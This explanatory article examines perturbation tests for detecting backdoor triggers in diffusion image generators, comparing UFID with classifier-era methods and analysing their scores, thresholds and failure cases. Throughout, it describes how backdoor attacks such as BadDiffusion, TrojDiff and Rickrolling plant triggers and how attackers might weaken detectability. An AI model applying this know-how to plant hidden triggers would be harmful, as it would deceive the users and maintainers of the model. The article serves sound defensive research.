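# Perturbation sensitivity as a test for backdoor triggers in diffusion models

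## Diffusion models, backdoors and triggers

Perturbation sensitivity is a test for backdoors in image generators. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The tester slightly changes the rest of the input, generates again and compares the images. An ordinary input should now produce a different image, while an input with a trigger should still produce whatever the attacker chose. The test works well on some backdoors and badly on others, partly because of how these generators make images.

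### From noise to image

The generators in question are diffusion models. Their training, as Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe it, takes a real image and adds a little random noise to it, then a little more, until after $T$ steps only noise remains. A neural network learns to run this backwards. If $x_0$ is the original image, its version after $t$ steps is

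$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise (a separate draw from a bell curve for every pixel value) and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to estimate $\epsilon$. Training lowers the squared error of that estimate.

Generating a new image starts with pure noise $x_T$. The network estimates the noise in it, and a sampler, the rule that turns such estimates into steps, removes part of the estimated noise. The network then makes a new estimate from the result, and the process repeats until it reaches the final image $x_0$. The original kind of diffusion model, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), commonly takes 1,000 of these steps.

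A text-to-image model also takes a prompt. In Stable Diffusion, the open model that most text-based attacks target, a text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors. The sampler then draws starting noise and denoises it step by step, with those vectors as an extra input to the network, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes this sequence. The decoder is necessary because the denoising happens in a compressed representation of the image, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that saves a lot of computation.

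Cross-attention lets the prompt influence the image throughout denoising. At certain layers of the network, each region of the unfinished image gets a set of weights over the words of the prompt, and these weights determine which parts of the prompt influence which regions (*From Noise to Nuance*, 2024). *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) draws the weights as a map for each word. For an image of a bear and a bird, it shows one map for "bear" and another for "bird" at successive steps.

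### Why two outputs differ

Two images from the same model can differ because the starting noise differed, because the sampler drew different noise along the way, or because the prompt differed. A perturbation test has to keep these apart. The middle one is the easiest to overlook. A DDPM step has the form

$$x_{t-1} = m_t + s_t\,z$$

Here the sampler computes $m_t$ by subtracting part of the network's noise estimate from $x_t$ and rescaling the result, and $s_t$ is a fixed number that sets the size of the last term. The last term adds new randomness because $z$ is a fresh Gaussian draw at every step except the final one, so two DDPM runs from identical starting noise can end in different images.

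Other samplers leave $z$ out. In the standard form of the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), the starting noise alone determines the image, or the starting noise and the prompt if there is one. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) found that 20 steps and 1,000 steps from the same starting noise often gave images with the same high-level features and small differences in detail. DDIM has a setting that brings the extra draws back, so a sampler's name does not always show whether it is deterministic. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) therefore uses the term "deterministic DDIM" when it states that the starting noise determines the image.

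If a tester changes one word of a prompt and the starting noise also changes, a difference in the picture may have nothing to do with the word. A tester who controls the software can keep the noise the same by fixing the random seed, the number from which the program generates it. Users of a hosted service may be unable to fix the seed, and then every comparison mixes the effect of the perturbation with ordinary variation from the noise.

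### Backdoors and their targets

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to produce a chosen output, called the target, when the trigger is present. On clean inputs the model should perform normally, so that a user who downloads it and checks the image quality notices nothing. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) demonstrated such a backdoor with an attack called BadDiffusion. The backdoored model generated faces from plain noise, but it generated one particular picture of a cat when a pattern of eyeglasses was added to the starting noise.

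The trigger is only part of a triggered input. Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, write the triggered noise as

$$x_T = (1-\gamma)\,\delta + \gamma\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

where $\delta$ is the trigger image and $\epsilon$ is ordinary random noise. The $\gamma\epsilon$ term is the surrounding input: it differs from one triggered input to the next while $\delta$ stays put. When the trigger is a word, the surrounding input is the rest of the prompt (and the starting noise still varies as usual).

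The attacks below recur in tests of this kind. The text-based entries draw mainly on *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs nine attacks under the same conditions. IBA stands for Invisible Backdoor Attack.

| Attack | Trigger | Target |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Pattern in the starting noise, such as a grey box or a stop sign | One fixed image |
| TrojDiff | Picture blended into the starting noise, or a patch on it | One fixed image, or any image of a chosen class |
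| VillanDiffusion | Rare word in the prompt, such as "mignneko" (also a noise version) | One fixed image |
| Rickrolling, target prompt | Non-Latin character that looks like a Latin letter | A scene the attacker described, in place of the user's |
| Rickrolling, target attribute | The same kind of character | The user's scene with a chosen attribute, such as a style |
| Personalization | Word or phrase tied to a mismatched concept | A different object |
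| BadT2I | Short text inserted into the prompt | A patch, a replaced object or a style |
| EvilEdit | Ordinary phrase | A replaced object |
| IBA | Sentence structure | Content the attacker chose |

Looking for an odd pattern or character will catch only some of these triggers. An IBA prompt need not contain any single suspicious word, and *TooBad* (2026) replaces the visible stop signs of earlier attacks with an optimised noise pattern that is meant to be imperceptible.

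For a perturbation test, the backdoor's target matters more than its trigger. A fixed-image backdoor produces the same whole image every time. A partial backdoor changes an object, a patch or the style, and the prompt still determines the rest of the image. Lin and colleagues divide partial backdoors into those that add a patch, add an object, replace an object or add a style.

Some attacks fall between the two categories. TrojDiff can target a class such as horses, so the output is always a horse but not always the same one. Rickrolling's target-prompt version replaces the user's description with the attacker's, so the output no longer depends on the user's prompt but still varies with the starting noise.

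Lin and colleagues measured how much of the user's prompt the image still follows when the trigger is present. They set up five attacks to turn a dog into a cat, had GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about everything else the prompt mentioned, and counted the share of questions where the image still matched. The share was 5.5% for Rickrolling's target-prompt attack, 30% and 60% for two versions of Personalization, 82% for BadT2I and 85% for EvilEdit. All five attacks nominally replace one object, but they preserve such different amounts of the remaining prompt that the label "object replacement" is a poor guide to how stable the image will be when somebody edits the other words.

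In the same experiment, the cat appeared 97% of the time for Rickrolling, 61% for EvilEdit and 40% for BadT2I, by GPT-4o's count. A real trigger can fail on any given try, so a few failures do not rule out a candidate.

The "fixed image" is also only approximately fixed. Chen and colleagues report a mean squared error (the average squared pixel difference from the target image) of around $10^{-4}$ for TrojDiff, whereas Lin and colleagues measured 0.07 for it in their benchmark, against 0.02 for BadDiffusion and 0.001 for the text version of VillanDiffusion. Different pixel scales or training set-ups might explain part of the gap for TrojDiff. Either way, a test that required identical pixels would be too strict.

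In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) tried ten trigger words and found that a trigger works best when adding it changes the text encoder's output a lot. "Mignneko" changed the output a lot on both of their datasets. "Anonymous" worked on captions of celebrity faces but did poorly on captions of Pokémon, where the encoder gave similar vectors with and without it. As that similarity rises, the model produces the target about equally often for clean and triggered prompts, so clean outputs can look suspicious too.

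BadDiffusion's training objective suits only samplers that add random noise at each step, so the attack performs poorly with deterministic ones. A tester might well switch to a deterministic sampler to remove unwanted variation, and thereby disable the backdoor being tested. VillanDiffusion adjusts its objective to the sampler and covers both kinds.

### What the defender wants to know

A defender may want to know whether a particular input contains a trigger, whether a candidate trigger is real, or whether a model has a backdoor. These questions need different evidence, so a method that works for one may be of little use for another.

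A service that receives prompts from strangers has to screen its inputs. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a perturbation test for this purpose that generates images from several altered copies of a query and rejects the query if the images are too alike. The service does not know which part of the query, if any, is the trigger, so a perturbation may damage the trigger itself.

A tester who has a candidate trigger is better placed, because they can hold it fixed and vary everything around it as many times as the budget allows. The candidate may come from trigger inversion (reconstructing a likely trigger from the model by optimisation) or from an odd word in a log.

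Before downloading a model, a person needs to know whether it has a backdoor. One confirmed trigger is enough to show that it does. Rejecting one candidate trigger, or finding that a thousand inputs pass the filter, proves very little, because the model may have another trigger that nobody has tried.

Papers sometimes classify backdoor defences differently. Guan and colleagues distinguish filtering inputs from judging a model, and note that the method in *TERD* (2024) does both and also inverts triggers. Lin and colleagues use "input-level" for detecting bad inputs or bad models, and reserve "model-level" for defences that remove a backdoor from the weights.

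### Access and scores

The defender's access also limits the choice of test. In a black-box setting, the defender sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access lets the defender also inspect the weights and internal activations, including the cross-attention weights, and so use several other signals. Perturbing and regenerating is appealing largely because it needs only black-box access. However, changing the starting noise requires an interface that accepts noise as input, and many text-to-image services accept only a prompt.

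Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are triggered, and recall is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags. If 10 inputs are triggered and a detector flags 12 inputs, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 8/12, or 67%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%.

A detector's precision depends heavily on how common triggers are. A detector that flags 90% of triggered inputs and 10% of clean ones has 90% precision on a test set with equal numbers of each. If only 10 of 10,000 inputs are triggered, the same detector flags 9 of them and 999 clean ones, so its precision drops below 1%. If a service rejected every flagged input, almost all the users it turned away would be honest.

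AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold or the proportion of triggered inputs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Many papers call it AUC.

Values below 0.5 look like mistakes but can be informative. Say the score is output stability, the likeness of the images a model generates from perturbed versions of one input, and the detector treats high stability as suspicious:

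| Input | Stability scores |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.62, 0.70, 0.81 |
| Triggered, partial backdoor | 0.55, 0.66, 0.74 |

There are nine ways to pair a triggered input with a clean one. The triggered input at 0.55 scores higher than none of the clean inputs, the one at 0.66 scores higher than one, and the one at 0.74 scores higher than two. The triggered input therefore scores higher in three of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.33. Six inputs are far too few to support a conclusion, but the same value on thousands would mean that the triggered images reliably vary more than the clean ones, the opposite of what the test relies on.

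Flipping the rule to treat low stability as suspicious raises the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.67, but the flipped rule can fail on a fixed-image backdoor. If that backdoor's triggered inputs scored 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, they would all rank above every clean input, giving the original rule an AUROC of 1 and the flipped rule an AUROC of 0. To choose the right direction, the defender would need to know what kind of target the attacker picked, which is usually not known when the backdoor is unknown.

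## The perturbation test step by step

The perturbation test comes from work on image classifiers, which are models that assign a label to a picture. A backdoored classifier gives the attacker's chosen label to any picture that contains the trigger. Adapting the test to diffusion models required a substitute for the label.

### The idea in image classifiers

A trigger that works on any picture is convenient for an attacker, but *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same property to detect it. If the trigger decides the label whatever else is in the picture, the defender can alter the picture heavily and check whether the label stays the same.

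They tried this on handwritten digits. To plant a backdoor, they stamped a small square in the corner of 600 training images and labelled all of them as 7. The trained classifier still classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, and it labelled 99.86% of digits with the square as 7. They then blended other digits into a picture of an 8. The predicted label varied from blend to blend when the picture had no square, but was always 7 when it did.

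STRIP's score for an input is the average entropy of the classifier's answers:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of blends and $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $i$ on blend $n$. A blend adds 0 to the sum if the classifier is certain of one label and 1 if it is split evenly between two. A low $H$ is suspicious. The formula measures only how undecided the classifier is about each blend, so a classifier that confidently gave every blend a different label would also score 0. The score still works because a blend of two clean pictures usually leaves the classifier undecided.

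The defender has no triggered inputs to calibrate on, so Gao and colleagues set the threshold from clean ones. They fitted a normal distribution to the entropies of clean inputs and chose the value that 1% of those entropies would fall below. With 100 blends per input, this threshold missed 1.85% of the digits carrying the square trigger. It missed none in four other combinations of trigger and dataset. They also suggested testing text inputs by replacing random words, reasoning that most replacements would leave the trigger intact.

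STRIP works poorly against triggers that affect only some kinds of picture. Gao and colleagues built one that made a classifier label aeroplanes, cats and five other classes as "horse" but had little effect on ships and trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered inputs still had different distributions, but a defender would need examples of triggered inputs to use the difference. Gao and colleagues therefore put such triggers outside the scope of their defence. Partial backdoors in image generators pose a similar problem because their output also depends on the surrounding input.

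Two later methods changed the perturbation. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes five copies of an image, multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at full brightness. The score is the fraction of copies that keep the original label. The method needs only the label, whereas STRIP needs the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, SCALE-UP had an average AUROC of 0.93 over six attacks, against 0.76 for STRIP. STRIP reached 0.99 on a visible patch but did no better than chance on WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image (0.48), and on ISSBA, which hides a different pattern in every image (0.50). Guo and colleagues attribute such failures mostly to the assumption that a trigger is static or the same for every input.

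They also found that clean pictures of some classes keep their label under brightening much more often than those of other classes. Correcting for this with 100 clean samples per class raised the average AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.933.

The other method, TeCo, comes from *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It applies 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity and records the level at which the label first changes. For clean images, the label tended to change at similar levels under most corruptions, whereas triggered images kept their label under some corruptions and lost it at low severity under others.

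TeCo's score is the standard deviation of those 15 levels. A clean image might fail at level 3 or 4 under every corruption, giving a standard deviation of about 0.5. A triggered image might survive eight corruptions completely, which TeCo records as level 6, and fail at level 1 under the other seven, giving a standard deviation of about 2.5. TeCo's average AUROC was 0.94 across datasets and attacks, and it required up to 75 extra classifications per input.

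In the same experiments, STRIP's AUROC fell to 0.28 for one CIFAR-10 model whose trigger differed for each image. By STRIP's measure, that model's triggered inputs were less stable than the clean ones. Whether a triggered input looks stable therefore depends on both the perturbation and the backdoor.

### From labels to images

UFID, the method of Guan and colleagues, perturbs the input noise and, if the model takes one, the text prompt, then measures how similar the resulting images are. It compares images because a generator outputs no labels to count, and it perturbs text differently because Gaussian noise can't be added to a prompt.

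For a model that starts from noise alone, UFID makes several copies of the submitted noise $x$ and adds a fresh random draw to each:

$$x^j = x + 0.01\,\epsilon_j$$

The values in clean starting noise have a standard deviation of 1, so the change is about 1% of that. It leaves a trigger pattern in the noise practically intact.

For a text-to-image model, UFID appends a random phrase to the prompt, drawn from a pool of unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man" and "Kitchen Dish Washer". For example, "A boat on a lake, oil painting" might become "A boat on a lake, oil painting Iron Man". This changes the input much more than 1% noise does, since it can add a new subject to the picture. But the original prompt stays intact, so any trigger word in it appears in every variant.

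By default, UFID makes four variants of the input. The model then generates five images, one from the original input and one from each variant. The algorithm has no step that fixes the random seed, so variation from the noise may add to the effect of the perturbation.

An image encoder then converts each image into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the image's content. The default encoder is a version of CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions. UFID compares two images by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

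### The score

The score combines the similarities of all pairs. Guan and colleagues treat the images as points in a network, with the similarity of two images as the weight of the line between them, and call the score graph density:

$$DS = \frac{\sum_{m<n} S_c\big(f(y^m),\,f(y^n)\big)}{|\mathbb{M}|\,(|\mathbb{M}|-1)}$$

Here $y^m$ and $y^n$ are two of the generated images, $f$ is the encoder, $S_c$ is cosine similarity, and $|\mathbb{M}|$ is the number of variants. UFID rejects the input if $DS$ is above a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise the user receives the image generated from the original input.

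Take one input and four variants. Five images make 10 pairs. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 if the input is clean and 0.95 if it contains a trigger:

| | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity of the 10 pairs | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Sum over the 10 pairs | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Divisor, 4 × 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The score is lower than the mean because the formula divides by 12 although there are only 10 pairs. In general, with all $|\mathbb{M}|+1$ images in the sum,

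$$DS = \text{mean similarity} \times \frac{|\mathbb{M}|+1}{2\,(|\mathbb{M}|-1)}$$

With four variants the factor is 5/6, so the highest possible score is 0.83, which five identical images would get. That maximum is 1.5 with two variants and 0.64 with eight, so a threshold chosen for one number of variants is wrong for another.

The published definition is also unclear about which images to include, because it gives the network $|\mathbb{M}|$ points although the batch contains $|\mathbb{M}|+1$ images. If the sum left out one of the five images, it would have six pairs, and the score would be exactly half the mean. The two scores would then be 0.30 and 0.48 if the averages stayed the same.

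This doesn't affect the AUROC, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged, but it does affect the decision to accept or reject a given input.

### The threshold

Guan and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ using 20 clean inputs. They generate one image from each, compute each image's average similarity to the other 19, and use the largest of the 20 averages as $\tau$.

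Those averages are plain means, without the factor of 5/6 that applies to the score, and the paper describes no step that puts the two on the same scale. Suppose the clean images are all portraits, so that $\tau$ is 0.82. The triggered input in the example has a mean similarity of 0.95, well above the threshold, but its score is 0.79, so the rule as written would accept it. If $\tau$ were above 0.83, the rule could never reject any input. An implementation should use the plain mean for both the score and the threshold.

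A less obvious mismatch is that the threshold measures how similar images from 20 different clean inputs are, while the score measures how similar images from five versions of one input are. With prompts, this probably makes the threshold too low. Five images from variants of the boat prompt are likely to contain boats and water, so they should resemble each other more than images from 20 separate prompts do. Taking the largest average raises the threshold, but there is no reason to expect it to offset this exactly.

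A more direct rule would run the whole test on each clean input and set the threshold from the resulting scores, as Gao and colleagues do with entropy. If a defender did this with 20 clean inputs and used the highest score as the threshold, another clean input of the same kind would exceed it about one time in 21. The calibration would take 100 generations instead of 20, but the defender would do it only once.

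UFID's results became steadier with more clean inputs but got slightly worse with very many. Guan and colleagues suspect that the additional samples bring in noisy information. A simpler explanation could be that the threshold is a maximum. The largest of many averages tends to be higher than the largest of a few, and a higher threshold misses more triggered inputs.

### Reported results

Guan and colleagues tested UFID on five attacks, some of them in several versions. The noise-triggered attacks ran on DDPMs trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The text-triggered attacks ran on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Their prompts were captions from CelebA-D (faces) or a Pokémon dataset.

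| Attack | Target in this test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | One picture of a hat | 1.00 (CIFAR-10), 1.00 (CelebA) |
| TrojDiff, fixed image | One picture of Mickey Mouse | 1.00, 1.00 |
| TrojDiff, class from the training data | The dataset's seventh class, horses for CIFAR-10 | 0.98, 0.96 |
| TrojDiff, class from other data | Handwritten sevens, for example | 1.00, 0.98 |
| VillanDiffusion | One picture of a cat | 0.96 (CelebA-D), 0.94 (Pokémon) |
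| Rickrolling, target prompt | "A drawing of a bird with blue eyes" | 0.90, 0.91 |
| Rickrolling, target attribute | Black-and-white photo | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Personalization | Toy cats in place of a dog | 0.82, 0.81 |

The test separated clean from triggered inputs almost perfectly when the trigger was in the noise. With text triggers, its accuracy depended on how much the backdoor's target constrains the generated image. VillanDiffusion, whose target is a fixed image, was the easiest to detect, and Personalization, a partial backdoor, was the hardest.

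The value of 0.87 for the black-and-white attack is surprising, because the user's scene should still vary. The encoder may place black-and-white pictures close together. That would help detection when most clean outputs are in colour, as they presumably were here, but it would help much less if the attack produced an attribute that clean outputs often share. Other researchers later re-tested UFID and found much lower values for this attack and several others.

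Guan and colleagues report that the score hardly helps against BadT2I's object-replacement attack. The trigger in this attack replaces a motorbike with a bike, and the resulting images vary about as much as clean ones. The researchers therefore also measure how well the image matches the prompt.

The experiment also used a narrower range of prompts than a public service receives. All the clean prompts in a test came from one set of captions, about either faces or Pokémon. Some prompts in real use would produce more varied images than a caption about a face, and others, such as a request for a famous logo, might produce less varied ones.

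### What the encoder changes

UFID's accuracy on text triggers depends heavily on the encoder. Guan and colleagues tried nine encoders: two trained to classify objects in ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photos), four versions of CLIP, and three versions of DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels.

| Encoder family | VillanDiffusion, Pokémon | Rickrolling, Pokémon | TrojDiff, fixed image, CIFAR-10 |
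|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (2 encoders) | 0.64 to 0.68 | 0.66 to 0.68 | 1.00 |
| CLIP (4 encoders) | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.89 to 0.94 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2 (3 encoders) | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.84 to 0.87 | 1.00 |

VillanDiffusion's target is one fixed image, so any encoder should give its triggered outputs nearly identical embeddings. The weak results with the ImageNet encoders therefore suggest that the embeddings of the clean outputs were too similar. An encoder trained to name objects in photographs may produce similar embeddings for different Pokémon drawings. If so, a better encoder would pick up the differences. A tester can check for this before trying any suspicious input by generating a few clean images that look different to a person and seeing whether the encoder separates them.

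On TrojDiff's fixed image, the AUROC was 1.00 with every encoder, but precision and recall varied a lot. The same happened with TrojDiff's handwritten sevens, where the largest DINOv2 encoder had an AUROC of 1.00, a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.67. These three figures are incompatible under the usual definitions. With equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, that precision and recall would mean that a third of the triggered inputs fell below the threshold and about 17% of the clean ones were above it, so the AUROC could be at most about 0.94.

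The figures would fit if precision and recall were averaged over the clean and triggered classes and all the errors were in one class. About two thirds of that class would then be on the wrong side of the threshold. On either reading, the threshold was badly placed for that encoder, even though the ranking was good. An AUROC of 1.00 means that a suitable threshold exists, but the defender still has to find it without seeing a triggered input.

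UFID can also work without an encoder. Guan and colleagues replaced the encoder with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure directly in the pixels. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 1.00 for TrojDiff's fixed image and 0.98 for its handwritten sevens, but it fell from 0.98 to 0.84 for horses. Copies of the fixed image, a cartoon character, match pixel by pixel, and the sevens nearly do. Horses can differ in pose, colour and background, so only an encoder that recognises horses will rate them as similar.

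### Other settings

Accuracy changed little beyond about four variants, and using more took longer, so Guan and colleagues chose four.

UFID also worked at poisoning rates (the share of training images that the attacker altered) from 5% to 30%, and its results were steadier at the higher rates. With fewer altered images, the backdoor may be weaker and sometimes fail to produce the target, and each failure lowers the similarity of the batch. In a batch of five, one failed image affects four of the 10 pairs. If those four pairs have a similarity of 0.60 and the other six have 0.95, the mean drops from 0.95 to 0.81.

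Image size had no visible effect either when Guan and colleagues enlarged the 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels. But enlarging an image adds no detail, so this is weak evidence about generators that produce detailed images at those sizes. The Stable Diffusion results, on images 512 pixels wide, are better evidence that the test works at high resolution.

### The cost

With the default settings, the model generates five images for every one it delivers. For TrojDiff on CIFAR-10, Guan and colleagues measured 0.82 seconds per input without the test, 1.56 seconds with the additional images, and 2.10 seconds with the similarity calculation as well. The total time rose by a factor of about 2.6 rather than five, presumably because a graphics processor can generate several images at once.

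That saving depends on spare capacity. A service whose processors are already busy would need nearly five times as much computation for generation. If a Stable Diffusion image takes 25 denoising steps, screening one prompt takes 125. STRIP added far less overhead. On road signs, where 10 blends were enough, making and classifying them took about 6 milliseconds.

A service that screens every prompt has to generate four extra images each time, mostly for honest users, while someone checking a single candidate trigger has to generate them only once.

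## Why a clean image should change and a triggered one should not

The perturbation test infers a trigger from stable images. That inference has three premises:

1. The images from a clean input vary when the tester perturbs the input.
2. The images from a triggered input stay much the same, as long as the perturbation leaves the trigger intact.
3. Little apart from a trigger makes a model's images stable.

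If these assumptions hold, a stable image is evidence of a trigger. The strength of that evidence depends on how often triggered and clean inputs give stable images. Suppose 95% of triggered inputs and 2% of clean inputs do. A stable result is then 47.5 times as likely with a trigger as without one, so the defender should multiply the odds of a trigger by 47.5. If 10% of clean inputs gave stable images, for example because the model had memorised some famous pictures, the factor would drop to 9.5.

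A tester who declares an input clean because its images vary is relying on premise 2. If a backdoor's triggered images also varied, the tester would wrongly declare triggered inputs clean, even if the other premises held.

### Trigger dominance

*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "trigger dominance" for the assumption behind premise 2, that the trigger decides the output and changes to the rest of the input make little difference. STRIP and its successors relied on the same assumption in image classifiers.

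With a fixed-image backdoor, training produces the dominance directly. In the formulation that Guan and colleagues use, a triggered training example at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_b + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\delta + \epsilon)$$

where $x_b$ is the target image and $\delta$ the trigger. The random noise $\epsilon$ changes from one example to the next, while $x_b$ and $\delta$ are always the same. The network has to reach the same image from every $\epsilon$, so training pushes it towards a function that gives $x_b$ whatever the surrounding noise is.

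An attacker could weaken this effect by training the trigger to produce a mixture of the target and some clean images, but would then give up getting the same picture every time. When Guan and colleagues tried this with TrojDiff, UFID's accuracy fell gradually as the share of clean images rose, but the attack itself soon failed. The mean squared error from the target jumped above 0.15, and at that level the images no longer resembled it.

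Text triggers need a separate check because many of them are meant to change only part of the image. Zhai and colleagues tested whether triggers dominate inside the model by measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold. They replaced one token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt with padding and recorded how much the coverage changed at each denoising step. They did this for trigger tokens, ordinary tokens in triggered prompts, and tokens in clean prompts, averaging over 500 samples.

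Removing an ordinary token from a triggered prompt barely changed the coverage in models with Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion backdoors, because the trigger had overridden the other words. It did change the coverage in models with BadT2I or EvilEdit backdoors, which can let the user's prompt determine most of the scene.

This experiment kept the starting noise fixed, so it tested only whether the trigger overrides the other words in the prompt. For a text-to-image model to produce the same picture every time, the trigger must also override the noise. In Rickrolling's target-prompt attack, the trigger probably overrides only the other words, since the images still vary with the starting noise.

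The detection results fit this reading. When Zhai and colleagues re-tested UFID, its AUROC was 0.73 on Rickrolling's target-prompt attack, compared with 0.96 and 1.00 on two versions of VillanDiffusion, whose target is a fixed image.

### The causal account

Guan and colleagues explain the stability of triggered images with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a clean input, an arrow runs from the noise to the image. For a triggered input, they add the attack as a common cause of the trigger in the input and the target in the output, which creates what they call a spurious path between input and image. The direct arrow from noise to image remains, but they consider its influence minor, so perturbing the noise should change the image little.

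A trigger causes its target in the ordinary sense. If a tester removes the trigger from the input, the target disappears, and if the tester puts it back, the target returns. Once training is over, the image depends only on the input, the weights and the sampler's random draws. The attacker influenced the weights but plays no further part. An association is usually called spurious if changing one thing would leave the other as it was. For example, hot weather raises both ice cream sales and drownings, but banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings.

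The word better describes the training data, where trigger and target occur together only because the attacker paired them. This explains where the backdoor came from, but the perturbation test runs on the finished model.

A plainer version of the claim is that the model is nearly constant over inputs that contain the trigger:

$$f(\delta + u) \approx c \quad \text{for nearly every ordinary } u$$

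Here $f$ is the model, $u$ is the surrounding input and $c$ is the target image. For a prompt, the plus sign means "combined with". A tester can check the formula by holding $\delta$ fixed and varying $u$. It has exceptions. For example, if a backdoor replaces one object and leaves the background to the prompt, $f$ still depends on $u$. The causal graph has the same arrows in both cases, so a tester has to find another way to establish whether the direct arrow is minor.

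Adding a little noise $\alpha\epsilon$ to a triggered input $\delta + x$ gives $\delta + (x + \alpha\epsilon)$, which is the same trigger on slightly different noise. A backdoor that works on all ordinary noise will work on this noise too. This step in the causal argument is useful without the graph, but it applies equally to large changes in $x$, so it gives no reason to prefer a small perturbation.

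### A generator with one pixel

A generator that produces a single number instead of an image makes it possible to calculate what a small perturbation reveals. Let the training data follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, which the rest of this section calls the spread. After $t$ noising steps, the data have mean $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,m$ and variance

$$v_t = \bar\alpha_t s^2 + 1 - \bar\alpha_t$$

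An ideal deterministic sampler, one with perfect noise estimates and very small steps, keeps each value at the same place in the bell curve as the curve changes shape. A value that starts one standard deviation above the mean ends one standard deviation above the mean. In symbols, this quantity stays constant throughout the run:

$$\frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,m}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

At the start, $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 0, so the quantity is roughly the starting noise $x$. At the end, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 1 and the quantity is $(x_0 - m)/s$. Setting the two equal gives

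$$x_0 \approx m + s\,x$$

In *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions*, Pierret and Galerne (2024) prove the corresponding result for any number of pixels, for data centred on zero.

We can treat a backdoored model as two such generators, one with $s = 1$ for clean inputs and one with $s = 0.05$ for triggered inputs. A perfect fixed-image backdoor would have $s = 0$, but we use a small positive value because training is imperfect. For the triggered generator, $x$ is the noise around the trigger, and the trigger itself stays in place.

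If the tester shifts $x$ by 0.01, the output moves by $0.01s$. If the tester instead replaces $x$ with a fresh draw, the old and new values differ on average by $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 1.13, so the outputs differ by about $1.13s$.

| Change to the noise | Clean output moves by | Triggered output moves by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 20 |
| Entirely fresh noise (average) | 1.13 | 0.056 | 20 |

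The ratio is 20 in both rows because it equals the ratio of the two spreads. The small shift provides no information about the trigger beyond what fresh noise provides, and the effect is much harder to see. A clean output moves by only 1% of its spread, so clean and triggered copies might be practically identical by a similarity score.

A small shift is still the practical choice for a service that screens unknown inputs, because the service can't replace the noise around a trigger without knowing the trigger. In this example, fresh noise would be the better choice for a tester who has a candidate trigger and can do so.

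### Two clusters

Real images fall into distinct kinds, which a single Gaussian distribution can't represent. Pierret and Galerne gave a Gaussian the same covariances as the photographs in CIFAR-10 and found that images drawn from it lacked structure.

Suppose instead that half the data lie around −1 and half around +1, each with a spread of 0.05. With one pixel, the ideal deterministic sampler preserves order, so lower starting values give lower outputs. Starting values below 0 therefore end in the cluster around −1, and those above 0 end in the cluster around +1.

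| Starting noise, before and after the shift | Output, before and after | Output moves by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000, 1.010 | 1.0238, 1.0244 | 0.0007 |
| −0.005, 0.005 | −0.87, 0.87 | 1.73 |

Both rows have the same shift of 0.01, but the output hardly moves in the first row and jumps to the other cluster in the second. The output from a clean input near a boundary between clusters can change completely under a tiny shift. A fixed-image backdoor sends all triggered noise to one cluster, so there is no such boundary to cross. This difference gives the perturbation test a second way to work.

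But few starting values are close enough to the boundary for a small shift to move them across it. If the shift is 0.01 times a random draw, as in UFID, about one starting value in 314 crosses, whereas drawing a new random starting value changes the cluster half the time.

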